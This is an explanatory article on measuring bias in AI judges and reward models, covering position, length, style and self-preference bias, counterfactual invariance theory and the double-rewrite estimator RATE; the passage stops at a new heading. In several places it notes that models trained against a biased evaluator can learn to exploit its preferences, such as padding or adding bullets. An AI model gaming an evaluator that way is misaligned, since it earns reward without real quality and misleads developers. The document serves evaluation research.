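# Counterfactual invariance tests for self-preference and style bias in AI evaluators

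## What are AI evaluators, and when is a preference a bias?

An AI evaluator is a model that grades or ranks answers, usually ones written by other models. Developers adopted evaluators because many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer that a simple program could check, and human graders are slow and expensive. Evaluators now help rank models on leaderboards, select training data and shape the behavior models learn. If a grade depends partly on something irrelevant, such as the answer's length or which model wrote it, the error can distort all three. Researchers test for this dependence using tools drawn mostly from the statistics of cause and effect.

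### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model that receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and writes a verdict. A reward model gives each answer a number. Developers train it on preferences (records of which of two answers somebody liked better) and usually use its scores to train another model.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early systematic account of AI judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer at a time. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when the judge is replaced.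 As a judge, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

Reward models normally score one answer at a time. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for evaluators, describes how they compare two answers by scoring each independently and picking the one with the higher score.

Either kind of verdict can be read as a probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one, so a judge about to answer "A" or "B" has already assigned a probability to each. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use the probability of the vote for A as the judge's preference score. This score carries more information than the vote. If a rewrite lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the score records the change, but the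 judge still writes "A".

The Bradley-Terry formula is the usual way to convert a reward model's scores into preference probabilities. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Only gaps between answers to the same question matter, so adding five points to every answer to one question changes no probability. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to such a shift. A score of 7 on one question and 4 on another is therefore little evidence of which answer is better.

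The two kinds have started to merge. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes a "generative reward model", a language model trained to reason in writing about two answers, score each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and then rank the pair on a scale from 1 to 6.

### Where evaluators work in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, bases 15% of its main index on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one judge drawn from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash makes each quality comparison. The company uses a panel partly to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. It converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

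Evaluators also filter training data. For its LLM-jp-4 models, the Japanese organization LLM-jp had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write reasoning and answers for most of its fine-tuning prompts, and then had the same model grade them. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), an answer stayed in the data only if it got 5 out of 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. If gpt-oss-120b overrates its own writing, these grades can't reveal it, because the data it wrote include no other author's answers for comparison. Other teams use different models for writing and grading. For *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, the developers wrote the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose GPT-5.4 as the quality judge to limit self-preference.

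In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a form in which the evaluator scores an answer on each item of a written list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, the Chinese lab DeepSeek dropped separate scalar reward models and has the model being trained grade its own answers.

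A judge's slight preference for one model has little effect on a leaderboard unless two models are nearly tied. If a judge turns an even match into a 55–45 one, the shift is worth about 35 points on the usual Elo scale. Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so if the whole rating moved by 35 points, the index would move by about a quarter of one percent of its full range.

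Reinforcement learning differs because it optimizes the model for whatever the evaluator rewards. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The optimal policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02. Suppose two equally good answers are equally likely at the start, but the evaluator gives the longer one 0.1 points more. At that β, the optimal policy makes the longer answer e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the shorter one. Real training may not reach this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

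### The biases that people already look for

Four biases come up often. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Style bias is a preference for a certain format or manner, such as bold text and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor answers it generated. Zheng and colleagues defined position bias and verbosity bias for judges in 2023, and they called self-preference "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology.

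Position bias is the easiest to test because swapping two answers leaves their text unchanged. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on only 24%. To correct for this, Zheng and colleagues proposed a method still in use, which is to ask the judge twice with the order reversed, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call it a tie. NVIDIA's reward model also judges each answer in both positions. Random ordering works too when there are many comparisons, since the errors tend to average out.

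There is some evidence that the problem has shrunk, but it is weaker than it looks. Soumik (2026) tested five newer judges in *Judging the Judges* and found position scores of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But each position pair consisted of two identical answers. The 2023 judges also returned ties on identical answers, and failed on answers that were merely similar.

### When a preference is a bias

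An evaluator is supposed to prefer some answers to others. A preference is a bias when the verdict depends on a factor that should not matter for the task. Counterfactual invariance, the property that changing such a factor never changes the output, makes this definition exact. Whoever sets the task decides which factors should matter. LLM-jp made detail one of its five criteria, so a judge that gave higher marks to fuller answers there was partly applying the criteria. The same preference would be a bias if the user had asked for one sentence.

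The definition matters most for self-preference. If a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 math problems and votes for itself on exactly the 80 where its answer is better, its raw self-preference rate is 80%, even though it made no mistakes. A judge biased toward its own answers could have the same rate. Roytburg and colleagues therefore take the average probability that the judge votes for itself and subtract the share of questions on which its answer is better. Here that gives 80% minus 80%, or zero.

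Even the subtraction can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the judge votes for itself on 8 of the 20 problems where its answer was worse, and against itself on 8 of the 80 where its answer was better. It still votes for itself 80 times and the net figure is still zero, but it chose its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer was worse. Researchers call this illegitimate self-preference. Those eight votes might not come from authorship, though, because a judge that got a problem wrong may well misgrade anybody's answer to it.

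### A long answer and a short one

Suppose a judge scores two answers to the question "Why does the Moon have phases?" The first, in 60 words, explains that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and that we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon goes around us. The second, in 240 words, gives the same explanation, adds that the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases, and ends with a friendly paragraph that contains nothing new. The judge gives the first answer 6 and the second 8. Did length cause the two extra points?

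Scores alone cannot establish whether a judge is biased toward long answers. A stronger model may have written the long answer, and stronger models write both longer and better. Strength would then be a confounder, a common cause of length and score. For example, a judge might ignore length and count only correct points. If a strong model's answers run to about 240 words and earn 8, and a weak model's run to about 60 words and earn 6, then length and score would correlate almost perfectly over a thousand such answers, even though the judge has no length bias. Among the strong model's answers alone, the correlation would disappear.

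Confounding can also hide a bias. If the weaker model pads its answers, their poor quality lowers its scores while the judge's preference for length raises them, so the correlation between length and score may be near zero.

One response is to compare only answers with the same author and accuracy. This helps, but only with confounders that someone has measured. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues argue in their work on reward models that preference data alone cannot fully identify which attributes (describable properties of an answer) have a causal effect and which are only correlated with quality.

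A better approach is to intervene by changing an answer's length and leaving everything else alone. Zheng and colleagues did this with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. If a judge prefers the padded version, the reason can't be that a stronger author wrote it. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and the correct verdict was the full answer. This second set catches judges that resist padding only because they always pick the shorter answer.

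An intervention compares what statisticians call potential outcomes, such as the scores the Moon answer would get in a long version and in a short one. The difference between those scores is the effect of length on that answer's score, and the mean difference over many answers is the average treatment effect. In medicine one of the two outcomes is always missing, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A judge, however, can grade both versions in separate calls, with no memory of the first. The second version is still hard to write, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct a mistake or change the tone. Zheng and colleagues, whose data could not settle the question of self-preference, wrote that a controlled study was difficult because one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

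The long Moon answer had room for the point about eclipses, which made it more complete, and that completeness may have raised its score. Completeness is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. It is legitimate for length to raise the score this way, but it is a bias if a higher word count raises the score when the content is held fixed. An analyst who wants to measure the total effect of length should hold confounders fixed but let completeness vary. Holding completeness fixed removes the part of the effect that acts through it, which is right only if the aim is to isolate the remaining effect.

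NVIDIA's training of Nemotron 3 Nano shows how easily preference and bias get confused. Responses got rapidly longer during training against the generative reward model, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that most of the growth was in the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The evaluator was given only the final answer, so the extra reasoning could affect the score only by changing that answer. Without this detail, the growth could look like a clear case of a model learning that its evaluator favors longer responses. NVIDIA still added a bonus for shorter responses to cut redundant thinking, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) kept the same adjustment.

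### Biases that nobody has named

Each of these tests checks for a bias that someone has already thought of. A tester has to think of length before padding an answer, and of authorship before checking whether a judge favors models from its own family. Artificial Analysis ran the authorship check for its legal benchmark and found minimal bias in its panel toward the judges' own model families. That result is useful, but it covers only one bias, which was chosen before testing began.

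An unnamed bias is a bias toward an attribute that no one listed. The judge in the Moon example might give extra credit to answers that open by restating the question, or that put a number in the first sentence. It could do this on every question and still pass the tests for position, length, style and self-preference. A model trained against it could learn to exploit the bias before anyone noticed. Intervention works well once there is a known attribute to change, but it is harder to say what anyone can find without a list of attributes to test.

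## What does it mean for a verdict to be counterfactually invariant?

Padding an answer and swapping the order of two answers both test whether the verdict changes when something irrelevant does. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of test into a definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They were studying text classifiers. For example, a program that rates the mood of restaurant reviews should give the same rating when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food".

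Let f be the classifier, X the text and Z an attribute that should not affect the output. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z, with all else left alone. Counterfactual invariance to Z is the requirement that, whichever two values z and z′ a tester picks,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

The definition allows exceptions only if their total probability is zero. It applies directly to an evaluator, where f is the score, X is a question with its answer, and Z might be the answer's length. Invariance must hold for each answer separately. If a judge's score for each of 999 answers stays the same at any length, but its score for the thousandth rises by a point when that answer gets longer, the judge is not invariant to length.

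### Three parts of an answer

Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts by causal role, without having to list what each part contains. The first part is not affected by Z, the second does not affect the label Y (the correct output), and the third is affected by Z and also affects Y.

In the long answer about the Moon, with length as Z, the explanation of the phases is unaffected by length, because the short answer has it too. The friendly closing paragraph and the point about eclipses are both there only because the answer is long, but only the point about eclipses makes the answer better.

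An invariant evaluator can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. It therefore gives no credit for the closing paragraph, as the tester wants, but it also gives none for the point about eclipses, which the tester may want to count.

### What ordinary data can show

An ordinary dataset contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition against it directly. Veitch and colleagues instead worked out which statistical pattern an invariant predictor must produce. The pattern depends on how the data arose.

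The text may cause the label, as when people read two answers and vote for one, or the label may cause the text. For example, a film critic may settle on a star rating before writing the review, or a test developer may ask a model for one correct answer and one with a planted error. Z and Y can also be associated for reasons unrelated to the text. They may have a common cause (confounding), or the dataset may include only examples that meet a condition that depends on both (selection). For example, a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews may contain most romantic comedies but only the excellent horror films, in which case genre predicts rating.

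| How the data arose | What an invariant f must satisfy | Name in research on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) is independent of Z given Y | Equalized odds |
| The text causes the label, possibly with confounding but without selection | f(X) is independent of Z | Demographic parity |
| The text causes the label, possibly with selection but without confounding, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y | Equalized odds |

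"Purely spurious" means that once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains all the text's information about the label. The theorem holds because an invariant f depends only on the part that Z does not affect. In the causal graph, this part is independent of Z, either outright or given Y, so f is too.

The two patterns can conflict. Suppose good answers score 8 and bad ones score 4, whatever their length. Then the score is independent of length given quality. But if 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, long answers average 6.8 and short ones 5.6, so the score is not independent of length overall.

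Veitch and colleagues also turned each pattern into a training penalty. They add to the training loss a multiple of the distance between the predictor's output distributions for different values of Z, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. For the conditional pattern, they compute this distance separately within each label. They tested both penalties on Amazon reviews whose text explains a star rating, after planting an artificial attribute in common words such as "the". Changing the attribute altered as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal structure, and at least 2.8% with the other. In a second test, with sentiment as Z, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to edits. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reward models by sorting answers into length bins and penalizing differences between the bins.

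The fairness names apply when Z is a protected attribute such as race. Demographic parity then means that each group gets favorable decisions at the same rate, and equalized odds means that the rates match among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness, which requires that each person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group, is the same condition as counterfactual invariance. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to one of the group measures, assuming that no causal effects happen to cancel exactly.

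Without that assumption, a predictor can match the pattern and still be far from invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with a binary example, adapted here to a judge that passes or fails answers. Suppose someone assigns lengths at random, and the judge passes half of the short answers and half of the long ones. The judge is invariant if half of the answers would pass at either length and the rest would fail at either length. But if half would pass only if long and the rest only if short, changing the length reverses every verdict. Both cases produce the same data. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often the verdict would stay the same after the change.

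The theorem assumes causal graphs in which any link between Z and the part of the text it does not affect runs through the label. Veitch and colleagues call these restrictive causal structures their main limitation. The assumption fails for evaluators because strong models write both longer and better answers. As a result, even a judge that counts only correct points fails the independence test, although it is perfectly invariant to length.

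### Editing the answer

A tester who can edit answers does not need these patterns and can compare the verdicts on the two versions directly.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, write down the pairwise version for judges that compare edited images. Let J(x₁, x₂) be the verdict (A, B or tie), and let T be a change that leaves quality as it was, such as adding a watermark. Invariance requires

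J(T(x₁), x₂) = J(x₁, x₂).

If T swaps the order of the candidates, the verdict should swap too, so A becomes B and a tie stays a tie. The assumption that T preserves quality needs separate evidence. Huang and colleagues checked it for the visual changes with other models and human annotators.

A judge's pairwise verdicts can hide a bias that its probability of voting for A would show. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a classifier that decided whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but gender swaps changed the classifier's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

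### Verdicts that change without an edit

In the definition, f always gives the same output for the same input. Many judges do not, so for them invariance should mean that each verdict has the same probability for both versions of an answer. A single changed verdict is then weak evidence of bias, because it might also have changed on a rerun with the same answer.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. An item's flip rate is the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs in which the verdicts differ. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, the mean flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flips were concentrated in close calls. Among the items on which Gemini's verdict ever changed, its flip rate was about 40%.

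This is the right kind of baseline for an edited pair, because that test also compares one run with another. If 6% of verdicts change after a length edit and 5% change on a rerun, there is little sign of a length bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for two OpenAI models, but that figure is not comparable, partly because the order of the answers varied at random between runs, so it includes position bias. It also measures the share of runs that disagree with the majority, rather than the share of pairs of runs that disagree with each other. If a judge votes 8 to 2 over ten runs, 20% of runs disagree with the majority, but 16 of the 45 pairs, or 36%, differ.

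Scores need a baseline too, especially if the tester ignores the sign of each change. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs on the same answer differ by 0.56 points on average. Huang and colleagues compare each average absolute change with two noise floors, one from reruns and one from a sham edit that changes nothing. Attributing the image to a named model moved Gemini 3.5's ratings for following instructions by 1.78 points on a ten-point scale, barely more than the sham floor of 1.75. Adding a small sticker to the image moved Kimi K2.5's ratings by only 1.05 points, but its floor was 0.27, so this is much better evidence of bias.

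Reruns measure the model's randomness, but not its sensitivity to harmless changes of wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the rate was 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from reruns, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the noise from paraphrases. The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit under test, because larger changes can flip more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the altered share of the text rose from 5% to 60%.

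These experiments used models that answer questions, but the same check makes sense for judges. Gender may still have an effect even if gender swaps and paraphrases flip answers equally often. Paraphrases might push answers in both directions while the gender swap pushes them all one way, and only a signed measure would show the difference. A low noise floor also doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. As *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out, a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable.

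### When the average effect is zero

Suppose adding bullet points to an answer raises a reward model's score by 0.4 on how-to questions and lowers it by 0.4 on requests for personal advice. A tester scores one answer to each of 50 how-to questions and 50 advice requests, with and without bullets. The average treatment effect is (50 × 0.4 − 50 × 0.4) / 100 = 0, but invariance fails for all 100 answers because each one's score changed.

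The win rate can also hide the bias. Suppose each answer competes with a rival, and its lead before bullets are added is spread evenly between −2 and +2 points. On how-to questions, bullets turn a loss into a win whenever the answer trailed by less than 0.4 points, which happens on 10% of them, or five questions. On advice questions, bullets turn five wins into losses. The answers still win half the time, but the flip rate is 10%.

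*A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) contrasts Neyman's null hypothesis, that the average effect is zero, with Fisher's "sharp" null, that the effect is zero for every individual. Counterfactual invariance is a claim like Fisher's. A tester who has both scores for each answer can check it answer by answer, apart from noise in the scores.

If the evaluator were a judge whose scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of 0.71, so one question would not be enough to detect an effect of 0.4. Averaging over the 50 how-to questions would reduce the standard error to 0.10, and the effect would be four standard errors from zero.

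Opposing effects can also partly offset each other in real judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested several cues that were supposed to raise scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect was small, but one cue clearly raised scores and two lowered them. Effects also varied with subject matter. The assumption that effects never cancel is therefore hard to rely on, since a finite test cannot distinguish exact from near cancellation.

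An audit should therefore report the mean signed effect, the flip rate with its baselines, and the effect for each type of prompt. The mean is enough to estimate how a bias shifts a leaderboard with the same mix of prompts, but it is not enough for training, because a model trained on the reward above could learn to add bullets to how-to answers and drop them from advice. Someone also has to choose the prompt types, and if the effect divides along some other line, the remaining clue is that the differences vary more than noise would explain. In the noisy-judge example, their variance would be 0.66 instead of 0.50, which is only just detectable with 100 questions.

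### When invariance is the wrong demand

Longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared answers written with instructions to be brief, instructions to be thorough, or neither. The thorough answers won most often and the brief ones least often, in line with how much information they contained. An earlier paper, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), found that GPT-4 generally preferred the longer of two answers by the same model, but noted that this alone did not show a bias, because the longer answers might have been more helpful.

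Full invariance to length would discard this information. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor does not generally have the best worst-case performance, because it ignores everything Z affects, even content that would help in every setting. For length, it is usually better to require invariance to padding, meaning that adding words without content should not change the verdict.

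A judge can also pass invariance tests by being insensitive, for example by giving every answer a 7. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) therefore measures both how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter and how often it changes after an edit that should. Its seven judges decided whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The harmless edits changed features such as formality, while the others made changes such as removing a "may" or widening the population a claim covered. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. When the verdict cutoffs were set to make the judges highly invariant, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

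Soumik's two sets of length pairs allow a similar check. Claude leaned slightly against padded answers and GPT-4o was close to neutral, but both preferred complete answers to cut-off ones. The two results together are better evidence of sound judgment than either alone.

Authorship is the hardest case because changing the author can change everything about the answer. If Z is the model that wrote the answer, then X(z′) is the answer another model would have written, which could differ in any way, including whether it is correct. Fawkes and Evans prove, for discrete variables, that if Z affects every input, then in almost all causal models the only invariant functions are constants. A judge invariant to authorship in this sense would have to give every answer the same grade. A useful test of self-preference therefore needs a narrower Z, such as the name attached to an answer or the wording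 used to make a fixed set of points.

Anthis and Veitch describe the same ambiguity for race. To ask how a risk assessment would have treated a Black defendant if he had been white, someone must decide whether his parents, schooling and neighborhood would also have been different. Statistics cannot settle that question, and different answers lead to different tests.

### Someone has to choose Z

Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which associations are spurious in a given application. Chen and colleagues show how much this decision depends on the task. For example, making an answer more formal should not affect a judge's verdict on whether claims fit the evidence, but it should affect a verdict on tone. Once the analyst has chosen Z, the definition requires the verdict to stay the same across all values of Z. It does not cover biases tied to attributes the analyst has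 not named.

Checking which attributes correlate with the label can identify candidates, but it can miss some that matter. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) builds artificial restaurant reviews from phrases such as "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing". If all the combinations are equally common, "isn't" by itself doesn't predict whether a review is positive, even though replacing "is" with "isn't" always reverses the meaning.

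Paraphrasing has more promise because it changes many attributes that nobody listed. If the paraphrases in Yang and colleagues' medical test kept the meaning, the answer changes beyond rerun noise were failures of invariance. A study of gender bias can rightly treat those changes as a baseline, but they are a finding for anyone looking for an unnamed bias. However, the flip rate doesn't show which change in wording was responsible. Ordinary paraphrases also leave many stylistic habits unchanged. If few of them add or remove a closing question, for example, a judge's preference for closing questions would barely affect the flip rate.

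## How can rewriting show what an evaluator responds to, when no rewrite is perfect?

To change an answer's length, tone or formatting, a tester has to rewrite it. An audit may need thousands of rewrites, so a language model usually writes them, and it often changes more than the instructions ask for. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever its instructions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable and uses a language model's approximations instead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates an attribute's effect from such approximations by rewriting each answer twice.

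### Three comparisons

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, starts with a set of answers, each labeled w = 1 if it has the attribute and w = 0 if it lacks it. R(y) is the evaluator's score for answer y. Re(y, w) is the text a model produces when told to set the attribute of y to w and change nothing else.

The naive comparison uses no rewrites. It is the mean of R(y) over the answers with w = 1, minus the mean of R(y) over the answers with w = 0. Any confounder in the dataset distorts it. The other two comparisons work answer by answer, and then average:

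| Comparison | If the answer has the attribute | If the answer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The version with the attribute always comes first, so a positive number means that the evaluator rewards the attribute.

Reber and colleagues give an example with a trivial attribute, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", and the new version scored −5.6. The single-rewrite comparison gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote its own version to start with "It" again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. The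 double-rewrite comparison gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, so the typos caused the two-point difference.

The second rewrite also helps reveal off-target changes. The original and the twice-rewritten review both start with a vowel, so they would get the same score if the rewriter had changed nothing else, but their scores differ by 2.0 points. Reber and colleagues ran this check on chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten twice for sentiment, and found that the distribution of scores had shifted. The check takes no extra work, but it misses any off-target change that the second rewrite reverses.

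### Which answers to average over

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean effect over all answers. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the mean over answers that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the mean over those that lack it. In the table, the middle column estimates the ATT and the right-hand column estimates the ATU. The ATE is their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

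These figures can differ because the two groups contain different answers. Suppose a dataset has 300 long answers, mostly to hard questions, and 700 short answers, mostly to easy ones. If shortening a long answer would lower its score by 0.9 points and lengthening a short one would raise its score by 0.2, the ATT is 0.9, the ATU is 0.2 and the ATE is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. With equal numbers of long and short answers, the ATE would be 0.55, even though the evaluator is the same.

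Whether to use the ATU or the ATT depends on the purpose. A developer who fears that training will make short answers longer needs the ATU, because it measures how much a short answer's score rises when the answer is lengthened. The ATT is more useful to someone who wants to know how much length contributes to the scores of a model's long answers. Reber and colleagues found that the estimates differed substantially for some of the reward models they tested.

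### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives unbiased estimates of all three averages under two assumptions. The typical error then shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it. For the proof, they divide an answer's features into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never alters (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may alter (such as grammar).

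The first assumption is that off-target changes do not depend on whether a rewrite adds or removes the attribute. Either way, the rewrite draws new values of ξ from the same distribution. The second assumption is that these changes affect the score additively, so the score is the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ.

For an answer that has the attribute, the double-rewrite difference is then

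[R₁(1, Z) + R₂(ξ″)] − [R₁(0, Z) + R₂(ξ′)],

where ξ′ comes from the first rewrite and ξ″ from the second. Both come from the same distribution, so the R₂ terms cancel on average and the effect of the attribute is left. A single rewrite would leave R₂(ξ) − R₂(ξ′), the difference between the original's off-target features and the rewriter's. For the misspelled review, that was the two points.

Reber and colleagues stress that the assumptions are sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all. The direction of a rewrite clearly matters for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to delete content. For example, a judge that ignores word count and gives one point for each correct fact gives the short answer about the Moon 6. A rewriter lengthens the answer by adding the fact about eclipses, which raises the score to 7, and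 then shortens it by deleting that fact, which returns the score to 6. The effect estimated by double rewriting is one point. That is a fair estimate of the total effect of length, including the part that acts through completeness, but not of the effect of padding, which is zero for this judge.

The same thing happened with sentiment in a sample that Reber and colleagues print. The original answer introduced a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o made it negative by writing "is unable to", which reversed the claim. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the original 0.107, the negative version 0.039, and the version GPT-4o turned positive again 0.109. Nobody can tell from these scores whether ArmoRM was responding to the negative tone or to the changed claim, even though the recovery makes the rewrites look nearly perfect.

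*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rewriting errors depend on whether a behavior is added or removed. For each of 50 pairs of answers, GPT-5-mini added a behavior to one answer and removed it from the other. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini then graded the edits from 1 to 10 on whether they changed the behavior and little else. Plain rewrites averaged 9.38 for adding and 7.97 for removing with GPT-5-mini as the grader, and 9.44 and 8.43 with GPT-4.1-mini. Removing a behavior cleanly is apparently harder, perhaps because a behavior can run through a whole answer.

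Double rewriting also requires that off-target changes not build up. If each rewrite adds polish worth 0.3 points, an answer that starts at 5.0 scores 5.3 after one rewrite and 5.6 after two. When the attribute itself has no effect, double rewriting then gives an ATT of +0.3 and an ATU of −0.3. These errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size, but a tester could easily mistake the gap between the ATT and the ATU for a real asymmetry.

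The additivity assumption fails when an off-target change affects the score more with the attribute than without it. Suppose a rewriter adds headings to everything, and a reward model gives half a point for headings in long answers but nothing for headings in short ones. Double rewriting compares a long answer with headings to a short answer with headings, so it estimates that length adds half a point. In the original answers, which had no headings, length added nothing. The estimate applies to rewritten text, which may be acceptable if the evaluator will mostly grade polished model output.

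The second rewrite may also fail to undo the first. One sample answer listed the advantages of solid-state drives in a few cramped phrases, and ArmoRM gave it 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its shortened version of that scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 with a single rewrite and 0.010 with a double rewrite. Part of the drop is a proper correction, because GPT-4o also tidied the list, and both rewritten versions share that change. But the shortened version still explained the first advantage, which the original had only named, so it was longer than the original and 0.010 may be too low.

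### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model's scores, so Reber and colleagues built tests in which they could be fairly sure of the answer. They first added typos only to movie reviews that start with a vowel, and scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the score. As they misspelled more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of this effect fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

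Single rewriting failed here because only one group had typos. If every review had contained them, the corrections would have lowered the estimate for vowel reviews and raised it for the others by about the same amount. With groups of equal size, the ATE would then have been close to zero. Single rewriting is therefore least reliable when the answers with the attribute are already messier or cleaner than the rest, which is common in real data.

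For a second test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that rates whether a review is positive, and measured its response to length. The effect should again be close to zero. They resampled the reviews in steps to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment. At the start, half of the positive reviews were long. By the end, all of them were, and all the negative reviews were short. The naive estimate changed sharply as the correlation grew. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward. In a third test, they measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM while strengthening the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect was unknown but should not have changed, and double rewriting again gave the steadiest estimate.

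These results are good evidence that double rewriting removes errors such as corrected typos. They are weaker evidence about how well it works for length in practice. A sentiment classifier's score probably depends little on whether a longer review contains more information, so the test would not reveal errors caused by added or deleted content. A harder test would use an evaluator whose scores are known to depend on factual correctness but not on length.

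Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice with GPT-4o cost Reber and colleagues about $60, or a quarter of a cent per review, so cost is little reason to skip the second rewrite. The choice of method also matters for deployed reward models, where double rewriting estimated much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison.

### Smaller edits

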